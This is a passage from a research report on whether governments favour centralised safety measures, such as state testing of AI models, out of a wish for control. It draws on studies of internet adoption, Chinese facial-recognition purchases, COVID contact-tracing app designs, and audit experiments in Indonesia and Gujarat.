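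Control is also divided within governments, between ministers and agencies. Magazinnik's lecture covers a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which public employers can't match private pay, so skilled people stay and build expertise only if they care a great deal about policy and are free to influence it. A minister who wants good testers may therefore have to give some independence to people with strong views of their own. The lecture also covers Rachel Potter's criticism that McCubbins and Schwartz treat agencies as too passive. For example, the US health department gave American women free contraception through a rule it wrote after the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, had passed. Many people credit the law itself, but its 2,400 or more pages don't settle the point. Similarly, an AI testing agency that writes its own methods may have more control over what ministers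 learn than the ministers do.

Even dictators sometimes prefer decentralised oversight. A 2009 paper by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin examines why some of them allow freer media. An earlier version, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, describes a ruler who has no elections or separation of powers to keep officials honest. The ruler can learn what officials are doing from either a secret service or free media. The secret service may collude with the officials it watches, and preventing that is costly. Free media combine information from many people and restrain officials, but they can also help citizens organise against the ruler.

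The choice depends on how much the ruler needs officials to do their jobs well. A ruler with plenty of revenue from natural resources needs this less, so the model predicts less media freedom in resource-rich countries. The paper reports data consistent with this prediction, both across countries and over time. Every ruler in the model wants to stay in power, yet some allow free media because they need the information, so a strong wish for control is not enough to predict that a government will choose a measure it controls. The collusion problem has a parallel in AI, since a state tester that depends on developers for access may be reluctant to upset them. But letting outsiders test AI models is a much smaller risk for a government than freeing the press is for a dictator, so the study is only a rough guide to how governments would choose.

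### How one choice fits two explanations

The following figures are invented, but they show why it is difficult to infer a motive from a decision. Suppose an official values each measure as

value = risk reduction × harm − cost + λ × control gained.

The safety gain in the earlier formula can be written as the share of the risk that a measure removes multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the harm is 100. State testing removes 0.30 of the risk, costs 10 and gives the official 10 units of control, so its value is 20 + 10λ. Open auditing removes 0.35 of the risk, costs 8 and gives no control, so its value is 27. The official prefers state testing only if λ is greater than 0.7.

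Now suppose open auditing might leak dangerous details, and the official puts the expected harm from leaks at 9. The value of open auditing falls to 18, and state testing wins even when λ is 0. More generally, if L is the expected harm from leaks, the official chooses state testing whenever 10λ + L is greater than 7. An outsider who sees only that choice can't tell an official who wants power from one who is worried about leaks, because either a high λ or a high L could explain it.

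The two explanations can also work together. With a λ of 0.4 and a leak cost of 4, the total is 8 and the government prefers state testing, although neither figure would have been enough alone. It would then be a mistake to ask whether control or secrecy was the "real" reason.

| Invented situation | State testing | Best alternative | State testing wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20 + 10λ | Open auditing, 27 | λ is above 0.7 |
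| Leaks cost 4 | 20 + 10λ | Open auditing, 23 | λ is above 0.3 |
| Leaks cost 9 | 20 + 10λ | Open auditing, 18 | λ is 0 or more |
| Leaks cost 9, but a vetted private auditor could do the work in secret at a cost of 11 | 20 + 10λ | Private audit, 24 | λ is above 0.4 |
| No leaks, but the official believes state testing removes 0.38 of the risk | 28 + 10λ | Open auditing, 27 | λ is 0 or more |

In the last row, the official rates state testing more highly than in the others. People tend to believe what suits them, so an official who enjoys control may honestly overestimate how well state testing works. The wish for control would then affect the decision through S, and the official could truthfully deny caring about power. The formula treats beliefs and wishes as separate, but in real decisions they are usually less distinct.

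### Fear of catastrophe as the cause

The claim is that a wish for control leads to central safety measures. But people who fear a catastrophe might favour central control because they think only a central body can prevent one. A survey would then find that people who like central control also like state testing, even though fear had produced both opinions.

To see how this might happen with the invented figures, suppose a leak does more damage when the danger is greater, because the leaked material would help someone cause the harm. If the damage from leaks is 9% of the harm and λ is 0, open auditing and state testing are equally good when the harm is 50. Open auditing is better when the harm is 40, by 2.4 to 2, and state testing is better when it is 100, by 20 to 18. An official who became more frightened would therefore switch to state testing without caring about control. If the damage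 from leaks didn't grow with the harm, more fear would favour open auditing, because it removes more of the risk. In this example, fear leads to centralisation only if openness adds to the danger.

A much larger example is the debate over whether Western countries should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They use "Western" to mean roughly "American". Centralising would require heavy involvement from the US government and might amount to nationalisation.

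The case for a single project is largely about safety, and people can make it whether or not they enjoy power. Companies that race each other may neglect precautions, and a single project would have no Western rival to race. Pooling computing power might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause at a dangerous moment. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect the model's weights from theft.

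Davidson and Hadshar find each argument weaker than it looks. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition can improve safety when customers want safer products or when companies examine each other's systems. China might respond to a merger by speeding up. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. A single project would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

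Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the White House. They think this would increase the risk of a coup and even of a permanent dictatorship. A well-designed project could have checks and balances, but a government can reverse its own policies more easily than it can get rid of a rival company. They conclude that a single project is "probably net bad", but stress that they are very uncertain.

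They also list what would prove them wrong, for example if only a central project could keep the weights safe, or if China lacked the computing power to keep up. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, and accept that a higher risk of AI takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. People who dislike concentrated power equally could therefore disagree about a single project because they estimate the other risks differently.

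Some supporters of centralisation say that it will happen anyway, so it is better to start early and do it well. They cite the rising cost of training, the chance that one project will pull far ahead, and governments' concern about national security. Davidson and Hadshar reply that high costs could reduce the number of projects but still leave more than one, and that regulators could require a leading developer to share access to its models. A government can also protect national security through defence contracts or partnerships with several companies.

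Fear of catastrophe can explain why a government gets involved in AI development, but not why it would choose to own a single project when other arrangements might also protect people. Davidson and Hadshar describe a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, leaving private companies to adapt the models and sell access to them. They also describe several competing projects that would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. If a government rejected every such compromise without giving a safety reason, fear would become a less convincing explanation. But Davidson and Hadshar's post argues about what governments should do and contains no data on what any government wants.

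### Evidence that could separate the explanations

To test the second premise and the third (that the wish for control changes decisions), researchers need cases where that wish varies while the hazard, cost and available expertise stay the same. If decisions change too, the wish is a likely cause.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to change who would hold the power. Suppose two departments could run the same test equally well. A minister who cares only about safety shouldn't mind which one runs it. If ministers support the test only when their own department would run it, they probably want something besides safety. The reported White House request to put US testers ahead of UK AISI looks similar, except that the hazard wasn't the same in both countries, because UK AISI had recently paused its riskiest cyber tests. The White House could have been guarding its control or worrying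 about British security.

A second approach is to offer officials an alternative that removes the innocent explanation for their choice. An official who says that secrecy requires state testing should be willing to consider private auditors with security clearance. In the table, an official who rejects such an auditor must have a λ above 0.4, whereas choosing state testing over open auditing revealed nothing about λ. The auditor must be a realistic option, since officials can fairly reject one who lacks the skills or would take too long to vet.

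Researchers can also check whether control continues after the original reason for it disappears. A body that kept a test secret only for safety has no reason to stop others from using it once it is public. Aviation and healthcare regulators left more of the auditing to private firms as their guidelines matured, which counts against a strong attachment to control in those industries. They may still have had a weak attachment, because they kept their authority over the firms and may have been glad to pass on the work.

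A change of decision-makers is harder to interpret, because a new minister may want more control than the last one but may also have different beliefs about AI risk. Following the same people over time, as Napolio and Rezaee did, avoids some of this problem. Emergencies are poor tests because they increase real dangers and make speed more valuable. Governments often centralise during them, and Scott notes that wars, revolutions and depressions encourage leaders to seize emergency powers.

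A threat to a government's own position is more promising, because it can increase its wish for control without making a technology more dangerous or expensive. Economists have used local unrest in China in roughly this way to study government purchases of facial-recognition technology.

Survey experiments could examine more directly whether the wish for control affects officials' beliefs about safety. Researchers would give officials the same description of a test, including its cost, accuracy and risk of leaks, and vary only whether the official's own agency or another one would run it. They would then ask officials how much the test would reduce the risk and whether they supported it. If officials rated the identical test as more effective when their own agency ran it, the wish for control would be influencing their judgement of safety.

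## Studies of which technologies governments adopt

The third premise is that a wish for control changes what decision-makers choose. Governments have been making decisions about the internet, police surveillance and public health apps for longer than about AI safety, so researchers have more data on those decisions.

### The internet

A ruler who faces no real elections has a reason to keep the internet out, because opponents can use it to organise, but also a reason to bring it in, because the police can use it to find those opponents. A wish for control could therefore either slow adoption or speed it up.

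*Information Technology Adoption and Political Regimes* (Corrales and Westhoff, 2006) explained countries' different rates of internet use by combining a theory about the characteristics of a technology with one about the institutions and society that adopt it. Television shows why both could matter. A few stations broadcast to everyone, so a government that controls the stations controls what people see. The internet also lets citizens write to each other, which is harder to control. But strict control of television may discourage people from buying one. *The Digital Divide* (Milner, 2006) cites research linking high television ownership to low government control of the channels, presumably because tightly controlled channels show less that people want to watch.

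Milner's study covers the early spread of the internet, from 1991 to 2001. She argues that autocratic rulers have more desire and more ability to slow it down. An elected government that blocked websites and read people's email would face voters and probably the courts. In Turkey, for example, a few conservative members of parliament proposed a closed national network, but the public didn't support it and the government refused. Jordan's government, by contrast, used high taxes and its telephone monopoly to keep prices up, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000.

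Her averages for 2000 have democracies ahead at every level of income:

| Countries | Population online in democracies | Population online in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 2% |
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | Nearly 30% | 17% |

Democracies also differed widely from each other. Close to 60% of Icelanders were online, but only 14% of people in France.

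Milner then looked at changes within countries over time, using regressions that covered between 139 and 170 countries. She controlled for income, population and urbanisation, and in some versions for telephone lines and the internet's spread elsewhere. She measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10. Each one-point increase was associated with about 3% more internet users, which amounts to roughly a third more over ten points. Two other measures of democracy gave similar results.

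These figures count people with internet access, not government decisions. Milner points out that investors may avoid an autocracy because its ruler can't convincingly promise not to interfere later. Internet access could therefore grow slowly because a ruler blocked the network or because companies were afraid to build it, and only in the first case would the government have chosen control.

In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann (2015) found a result that seems to contradict Milner's. They studied up to 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010, and used press censorship as a sign of how much each regime cared about controlling public opinion. A rise of ten points on a 100-point censorship scale predicted about 0.3 percentage points more of the population online a year later, after allowing for how many people were online already. If rulers saw the internet mainly as a threat,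 the heaviest censors should have expanded it least. The effect is small, although on average only about 5% of people in these countries were online. Income mattered much more, since in the same model a doubling of income per head predicted an increase of about 2.3 points.

Rød and Weidmann think censoring regimes wanted the internet because they could use it. State companies often provide the connections, so they can monitor traffic and identify subscribers. This can help a regime even when few people are online, because the people most likely to challenge it belong to the educated, urban groups that get access first. Blocking a website also warns readers that the government is watching, because they see a notice on the screen.

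Using censorship from three years earlier gave a similar result, and more internet use didn't predict more censorship later, so the internet's growth probably didn't cause the censorship. But a government that planned to expand the internet to increase trade might have tightened its control of the press beforehand, in which case the desire for economic growth would explain the expansion. Rød and Weidmann controlled for trade and income, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They also found that the internet had no effect on moves towards democracy, so expanding it doesn't seem to have threatened these regimes as optimists predicted.

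The findings are compatible, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Milner compared democracies with autocracies and followed countries that moved between the two, while Rød and Weidmann looked only at autocracies. The period studied also matters. Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, compared regime types in each year from 1996 to 2013 and found that autocracies had caught up considerably. By 2013 the difference was no longer significant, and monarchies were ahead of democracies. He argues that autocracies adopt the internet at similar rates once its economic benefits outweigh the risk to the regime.

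In Saudi Arabia, for example, less than 1% of people were online in 2000, according to Milner. Rød and Weidmann report that the country later had 15 million internet users, even though its average censorship score was 80, compared with 69 for autocracies as a whole. The royal family probably cared no less about control by then. It more likely allowed the growth because it had learned how to filter and monitor the internet, and because staying offline had become more expensive.

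A ruler's wish for control doesn't predict which technologies the ruler will adopt unless we also know how each technology affects the ruler's power (K in the choice model). For the internet, K may have been negative in 1995 and positive in 2010. A researcher who estimates K only after seeing the adoption figures can make the theory fit either adoption or rejection. The same problem would arise with open auditing of AI, which one minister might see as a threat and another as free information about companies.

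### Facial recognition after local unrest

The effect of facial recognition on a government's power is easier to describe, since police can use it to identify and follow people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local authorities in China bought more of the technology after unrest.

"AI-tocracy" measures unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. To measure purchases, it matches the suppliers in almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. This identified 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

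State control of the Chinese media could distort the record of unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

Their basic method compares each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

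The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as the size of their police forces. The quarter effect removes nationwide changes, such as a new national surveillance programme. The controls include local income, population, government revenue and the facial recognition the police already had. β is then the additional purchasing that follows an increase in unrest.

They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest went with an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases (β). About 18 more incidents in one quarter went with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose most in the quarter after it and then fell back. This makes it less likely that the police were already buying because they expected trouble.

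Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A factory closure, for example, might lead to both protests and theft, and the police might buy cameras because of the theft. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate unrest that happened for reasons unconnected with police plans. They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The most important was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere.

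In the second step, the researchers found that purchases rose after the part of unrest that the weather could predict, with estimates of 0.35 to 0.38. The method assumes that weather affects purchases only by affecting unrest. Storms can also damage the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue made no difference. When the researchers used the weather without unrest elsewhere, it didn't predict purchases.

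The size of the effect is less certain. The main estimates come from one random division of the data. Over 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore a safer estimate than the higher figure.

Public security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, which suggests that they meant to use the software and not just to appear active. Agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This supports the idea that policing really changed, but it also suggests that officials may have hoped to save on staff.

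Beraja and colleagues next tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually leads to unrest, and found that it had less effect in prefectures where the police had built up more facial recognition. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

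The contracts also changed what the companies produced. Beraja and colleagues called a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest in the prefecture, though they couldn't observe the motive directly. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies that never won government contracts showed no sign of losing out.

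This effect on companies complicates the fourth premise, that the mix of measures differs from what safety alone would select. If purchases made for control improve a technology or make it cheaper, later officials may choose it on its merits, even if they don't care about control. A study of those later choices would find no preference for control, even though an earlier preference had made the technology attractive. Something similar could happen in AI testing if a government funded its own laboratories for years while independent auditors struggled to find money.

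### How far a police tool resembles a safety measure

Beraja and colleagues give good evidence that governments buy tools of control when they feel threatened. This finding is harder to apply to AI safety. When police buy facial recognition to prevent protests, their purpose is control. State-run tests of AI models also serve to find dangers, so even an official with no interest in power would have a reason to want them.

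The unrest was both the threat to the government and the problem the tool was supposed to solve, so it also changed more than the government's wish for control. Some of it may have put people in danger, so officials may have been trying to protect the public as well as themselves. A closer test would be whether officials who had just been through unrest became more likely to choose state testing over independent testing of the same AI model, because the unrest would then have nothing to do with how dangerous the model was.

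The contracts also don't show what the police turned down, so we don't know whether they could have had a less intrusive system that worked as well as the facial recognition they bought.

The cases also differ in who could resist. Protesters in a Chinese city could not block the contract, and the suppliers welcomed it. AI safety measures usually apply to developers, who have lawyers and lobbyists and often hold the only copy of the model.

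### Two designs for contact tracing

Contact-tracing apps are a closer comparison, because governments could choose between two designs with the same safety purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these apps warned people who had recently been near someone with the virus. In *Privacy versus Public Health?* (2021), the philosophers Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen compare the centralised design, in which a server matches contacts, with the decentralised one, in which each phone does its own matching.

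Both designs use Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal. Each phone sends out a code that changes frequently and stores the codes it picks up from nearby phones. Suppose Ana and Ben sit next to each other on a train, and Ana later learns she is infected.

With *on-device matching*:

1. Ana's phone creates its own codes. On the train, her phone and Ben's exchange codes, and each stores the other's.
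2. When Ana reports her infection, her phone uploads the codes that it sent out while she was infectious.
3. A server sends Ana's codes to every phone that has the app.
4. Ben's phone finds one of them among the codes it stored on the train, and warns him.

With *central-server matching*:

1. The server gives each user a permanent pseudonym, such as a number. It also creates the changing codes and sends them to the phones.
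2. Ana's and Ben's phones exchange codes on the train, as before.
3. When Ana reports her infection, her phone uploads the codes that it collected from other people, including Ben's.
4. The server looks up whose pseudonym belongs to each code, and warns Ben.

The main difference is which codes leave Ana's phone. With on-device matching, the phone sends her own codes, and the server has no record that she met Ben. With central matching, it sends her contacts' codes, so the server can link her pseudonym to his. With enough reports, whoever runs the server could build a map of who meets whom (a *social graph*), but they would still need to connect the pseudonyms to real people.

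Both designs need a server, so "decentralised" describes where the matching happens and who holds the record of contacts. A government that chooses on-device matching gives up much of one of the four powers, the ability to see the results. It can still decide, as far as the phone's software allows, what counts as a contact and what people should do when they receive a warning.

### How Apple and Google changed the choice

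The UK's contact-tracing app initially used a central server. It followed a proposal by epidemiologists who wanted people to report symptoms before they had a test result, which required central records to work well. Privacy advocates objected that a government could misuse a central database or that someone could break into it. The European Parliament sided with them in a resolution demanding decentralised storage for all the data, because it feared abuse and a loss of public trust.

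Apple and Google, which make the operating systems that nearly all smartphones use, then announced that they would support only governments that developed decentralised apps. They offered tools for detecting contacts accurately and for keeping the app running in the background. Running in the background is essential because a contact-tracing app that stops detecting contacts when its owner opens another app will miss many of them.

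According to White and van Basshuysen, the UK continued with its central app for a while but couldn't solve the app's technical problems alone. It eventually adopted a decentralised design that met Apple and Google's conditions, while beginning to play down the importance of contact-tracing apps. Germany also planned a central system but switched so that it could work with the two companies.

White and van Basshuysen say that Australia and Singapore also considered or pursued a central app and then switched. This is doubtful, and both may have kept their central servers. If they did, a government could refuse the companies' terms, provided it accepted a less reliable app or found its own way around the problem.

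The UK's first choice of a central server doesn't prove that it wanted control over records of its citizens' contacts, because a government that simply followed the epidemiologists' proposal would have made the same choice. The later switch is more informative. The disease was still spreading, and there is no sign that ministers had come to value privacy more or central records less, but the terms on which they could get a working app had changed.

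Apple's and Google's motives are just as hard to determine. They may have cared about their customers' privacy, feared for their reputations or wanted to keep governments out of their systems. Contact records stayed on millions of separate phones, but because the two companies set the design for many countries, control over how the system worked became more concentrated than when each government was designing its own app.

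### Did the decentralised apps give up effectiveness?

White and van Basshuysen argue that on-device matching made the apps less useful. They start from the need to trace contacts quickly. People with COVID-19 can infect others soon after catching it, often before they have symptoms. The apps required a positive test, which takes time to get. They cite modelling by Hinch and colleagues, who found that a delay of even half a day in tracing contacts could decide whether an epidemic stayed under control.

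Letting people report as soon as they felt ill would save that time, but it would also cause false alarms. Many people with a cough don't have COVID-19, and a few might lie to cause trouble. One solution is to quarantine contacts and release them after, say, three days if the person who reported hasn't confirmed the infection with a test. This fails when tests are scarce or slow, because either healthy people stay at home for longer or infected people are released because a result was late.

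A central server can also check a report against what happens to the person's contacts. If Ana reports symptoms and several of her contacts fall ill over the following days, her report was probably right. If no more of them fall ill than would be expected by chance, it was probably a false alarm, and the server can release the rest from quarantine. The server can do this because permanent pseudonyms let it follow the same people over time. With on-device matching, Ben's phone has only the codes of people he met, and the server has only the codes of people who reported an infection, so neither has enough data to show what happened to Ana's contacts as a group.

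The logic is sound, but it describes an advantage that central apps could have had. White and van Basshuysen give no evidence that these apps did better in practice, and they acknowledge that the existing apps still required a positive test before anyone could send a warning. A central app with that rule gives up privacy without gaining the speed. Detecting false alarms also depends on many people using the app. If a fifth of the population has it, someone with ten contacts will on average have only two in the system, and two people staying healthy is weak evidence that a report was wrong.

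They also dispute the claim that on-device matching protects privacy by design. When Ana reports her infection, her codes go out to every user. A neighbour who had recorded the code from her phone could compare it with the published list and learn that she was ill. Phones also hold more information in the decentralised design. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, whom they cite, imagines a burglary in which a sensor picks up the code from the burglar's phone. For the next two weeks, police could inspect suspects' phones for a match. He also considers a phone much easier to hack than a central server.

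White and van Basshuysen suggest comparing the designs by the probability of each kind of breach multiplied by the harm it would do. Many users may not consider a leak of the whole social graph worse than the exposure of a few infected people, even though it sounds worse. In a survey by Li and colleagues that White and van Basshuysen cite, people were more worried about the weaknesses of the decentralised design and more willing to install a central app, even though the researchers had assumed that the authorities could identify users directly. People don't always install what they say they would, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a central system would have put the public off.

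If White and van Basshuysen are right, the governments that switched to decentralised apps adopted a less effective measure for reasons that had little to do with their own wish for control. More governments would then have chosen decentralised apps than public health alone would justify. This would be the opposite of the bias towards central measures that the claim about control predicts.

### What the comparison of countries adds

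Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Country- and app-level factors affecting the adoption and evaluation*, collected data on 267 COVID-19 apps from Apple's and Google's stores in early 2021. By "adoption" they mean the number of people who installed an app, which is closer to deployment in this report's terms. They found no clear difference in installations between apps from democracies and other apps. The best estimate was 23% fewer for apps from democracies, but plausible values ranged from 74% fewer to more than twice as many.

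Who made the app and what it did mattered much more. Government apps had about eight times as many installations as others, controlling for other factors, and apps with contact tracing had about four and a half times as many as those without. So people didn't avoid government apps in general, though governments could also advertise their apps or tell people to use them, which a small company couldn't.

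Wu and colleagues also examined which apps included contact tracing at all, which is closer to a test of what developers and governments chose. The odds were 3.7 times as high for apps from democracies. If contact tracing appealed mainly to governments that wanted to monitor their citizens, we might expect the opposite. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 10.8, and the sample is unbalanced. Almost a third of the apps came from the United States, only 12 of the countries and regions were non-democratic, and none of the apps came from mainland China. An autocracy that traced its citizens through phone companies or existing apps wouldn't appear in the figures.

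We also can't tell from the study whether autocracies preferred central servers, because Wu and colleagues didn't record which design each app used. A better test would compare the designs governments first proposed, before Apple and Google announced their terms, because the final designs reflect the companies' preferences as well as the governments'. It would also control for the advice those governments had from epidemiologists.

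### When a wish for control has an effect

Chinese police forces could buy the facial-recognition software they wanted because thousands of companies made it and were happy to sell it. The British government had money, legal authority and an urgent public purpose, but it couldn't make a phone's operating system keep its app running. Apple and Google could decline to help with a design they didn't support, so they didn't need a veto over British policy.

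Parliament might have been able to pass a law compelling the companies, but that would have taken time during an epidemic, and they could have challenged it or threatened to withdraw products. A small country would have had even less leverage, while the United States, where both companies have their headquarters, would have had more.

The third premise therefore needs a condition. A wish for control can change which measures a government adopts, as the Chinese purchases suggest, but only if the government can carry out its choice without relying on anyone who objects. State testing of closed AI models often does not meet this condition, because the tester needs access that only the developer can give.

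## Experiments comparing central inspection with local monitoring

Officials may also choose central measures because they work better. A higher S would then explain the choice, and λ could be zero. Economists have tested parts of this idea in field experiments that randomly assign different kinds of monitoring to similar places, so any later difference between the places is probably due to the monitoring. The experiments covered roads, factories and clinics, but as in AI safety, the people being inspected usually know more than the inspector and may have reasons to hide what they know.

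### Road building in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the most direct comparison, an experiment that tested both central and local monitoring. It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members could steal, for example by billing for rock that never arrived or claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for free.

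To test central inspection, Olken used the national government's audit agency, which normally checked about 4% of projects. Villages in the audit group learned before construction began that the agency would definitely check their project. The auditors would examine the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

The local treatment used existing meetings, where the building team had to explain its spending to the village before it received the next instalment of money. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most belonged to the local elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In some villages they attached an anonymous comment form, and a member of the team read out a summary of the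 replies.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel disappears even when nobody steals, so the researchers built four short test roads to find out how much. They then calculated

missing share = log(spending the village reported) − log(spending the researchers estimated),

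which is roughly the proportion of the money that had gone missing.

The table gives the change in the missing share, in percentage points. Each range covers three ways of doing the statistics.

| Treatment | Road only | Road and smaller works, such as culverts |
|---|---|---|
| Government audit | 4.8 to 8.5 lower | 8.6 to 9.1 lower |
| Invitations | 2.1 to 3.0 lower | 2.9 to 3.2 lower |
| Invitations with comment forms, all villages | 1.5 to 2.4 lower | 2.5 to 2.7 lower |
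| The same, sent out through neighbourhood heads | 2.2 to 3.8 higher | 1.0 to 2.4 higher |
| The same, sent out through schools | 5.2 to 8.6 lower | 6.4 to 7.8 lower |

Olken estimated that the audits cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%, from 27.7% in villages without them. Neither kind of participation had an average effect distinguishable from zero. An official who saw only these averages would have good reason to prefer government auditors.

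But comment forms sent home with schoolchildren did almost as well as the audits. The estimates for the schools are less certain, since they rest on fewer villages and only one of the six is significant at the usual 5% level, compared with four of the six for the audits. Even so, Olken randomly assigned whether schools or neighbourhood heads delivered the forms, and there is a plausible reason why the schools did better. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given the forms to people who liked the project. Their forms came back with better marks, even though more money was missing in those villages. Comparing well-run audits with badly run participation would therefore exaggerate the advantage of central control.

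### What villagers noticed and what auditors could prove

Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but made no clear difference to missing materials, which accounted for about two-thirds of road spending. Olken attributes this to workers having a personal reason to complain about wages. A worker who discovered that the team had billed for his unpaid work might get the money himself. The whole village would share the benefit of a better road, so each person could leave it to someone else to check the materials, which is known as the *free-rider problem*. Olken also found evidence for this explanation: invitations did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from outside the village and couldn't attend the meetings.

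He also argues that villagers didn't lack information about materials, because their suspicions matched the projects that had overpaid for them. This argument is weaker, because nearly all the theft came from inflated quantities rather than inflated prices, and villagers' suspicions didn't match the missing quantities. They may have been unable to tell how much rock lay under the surface.

Even in villages that knew an audit was certain, nearly 20% of the money was still missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which rarely gave prosecutors enough evidence for a case. Villagers did some of the punishing instead. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%. Central inspection seems to have worked best when local voters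 could act on the findings.

Audits also shifted some of the favouritism into hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road, when only 30% of households had anyone working on it. Olken thinks this was probably another form of corruption, but accepts that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

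Each audit cost about $335, and Olken estimated a net benefit of about $250 per village. He did this calculation only for the audits, so we can't tell from his figures whether comment forms sent through schools would have been better value. He also warns that auditors who return to the same villages year after year may become easier to bribe.

### Changing how Gujarat's pollution auditors worked

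In Gujarat, a state in western India, the regulator relied on private auditors. The state's High Court had required heavily polluting factories to hire them since 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

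| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays, about 24,000 rupees on average ($480) | A central pool pays 45,000 rupees on average ($900) |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator can cancel an auditor's certificate but barely reviews reports | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
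| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay depends on accuracy |

The parts depended on each other:

- *Random assignment* stopped factories from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Repeat checks alone would have left auditors wanting a reputation for leniency, since it would help them get hired again.
- *The central pool* meant that an auditor's fee didn't depend on pleasing the factory. The usual fee was also too low to cover a proper set of measurements, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their figures. The new fee covered the work.
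- *Repeat checks* made it risky to take the higher fee and still invent the readings, or to accept a bribe from the factory.
- *Accuracy pay* gave auditors a direct reason to measure carefully. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided by the normal spread of readings. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged the two. A perfect match scored zero, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution on average. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another might still score well.

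Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Gujarat already had rules against such misreporting, including a ban on auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Rotation evidently was not enough while each factory still chose and paid its next auditor.

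Under the reformed system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a factory as within the limit, a fall of about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

Average factory pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme readings. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mostly reserving serious penalties for extreme pollution, so that honest reports changed behaviour mainly where such a penalty was likely. The regulator cut off utilities or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was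 over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence that accuracy pay had an effect, because reported pollution under the new system jumped when that pay began. But this compares two years rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else may also have changed.

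The reform centralised only part of the system. Private firms still ran the tests, but a central body chose and paid the firms and had their work checked. The same questions about who chooses and pays auditors arise with AI auditors.

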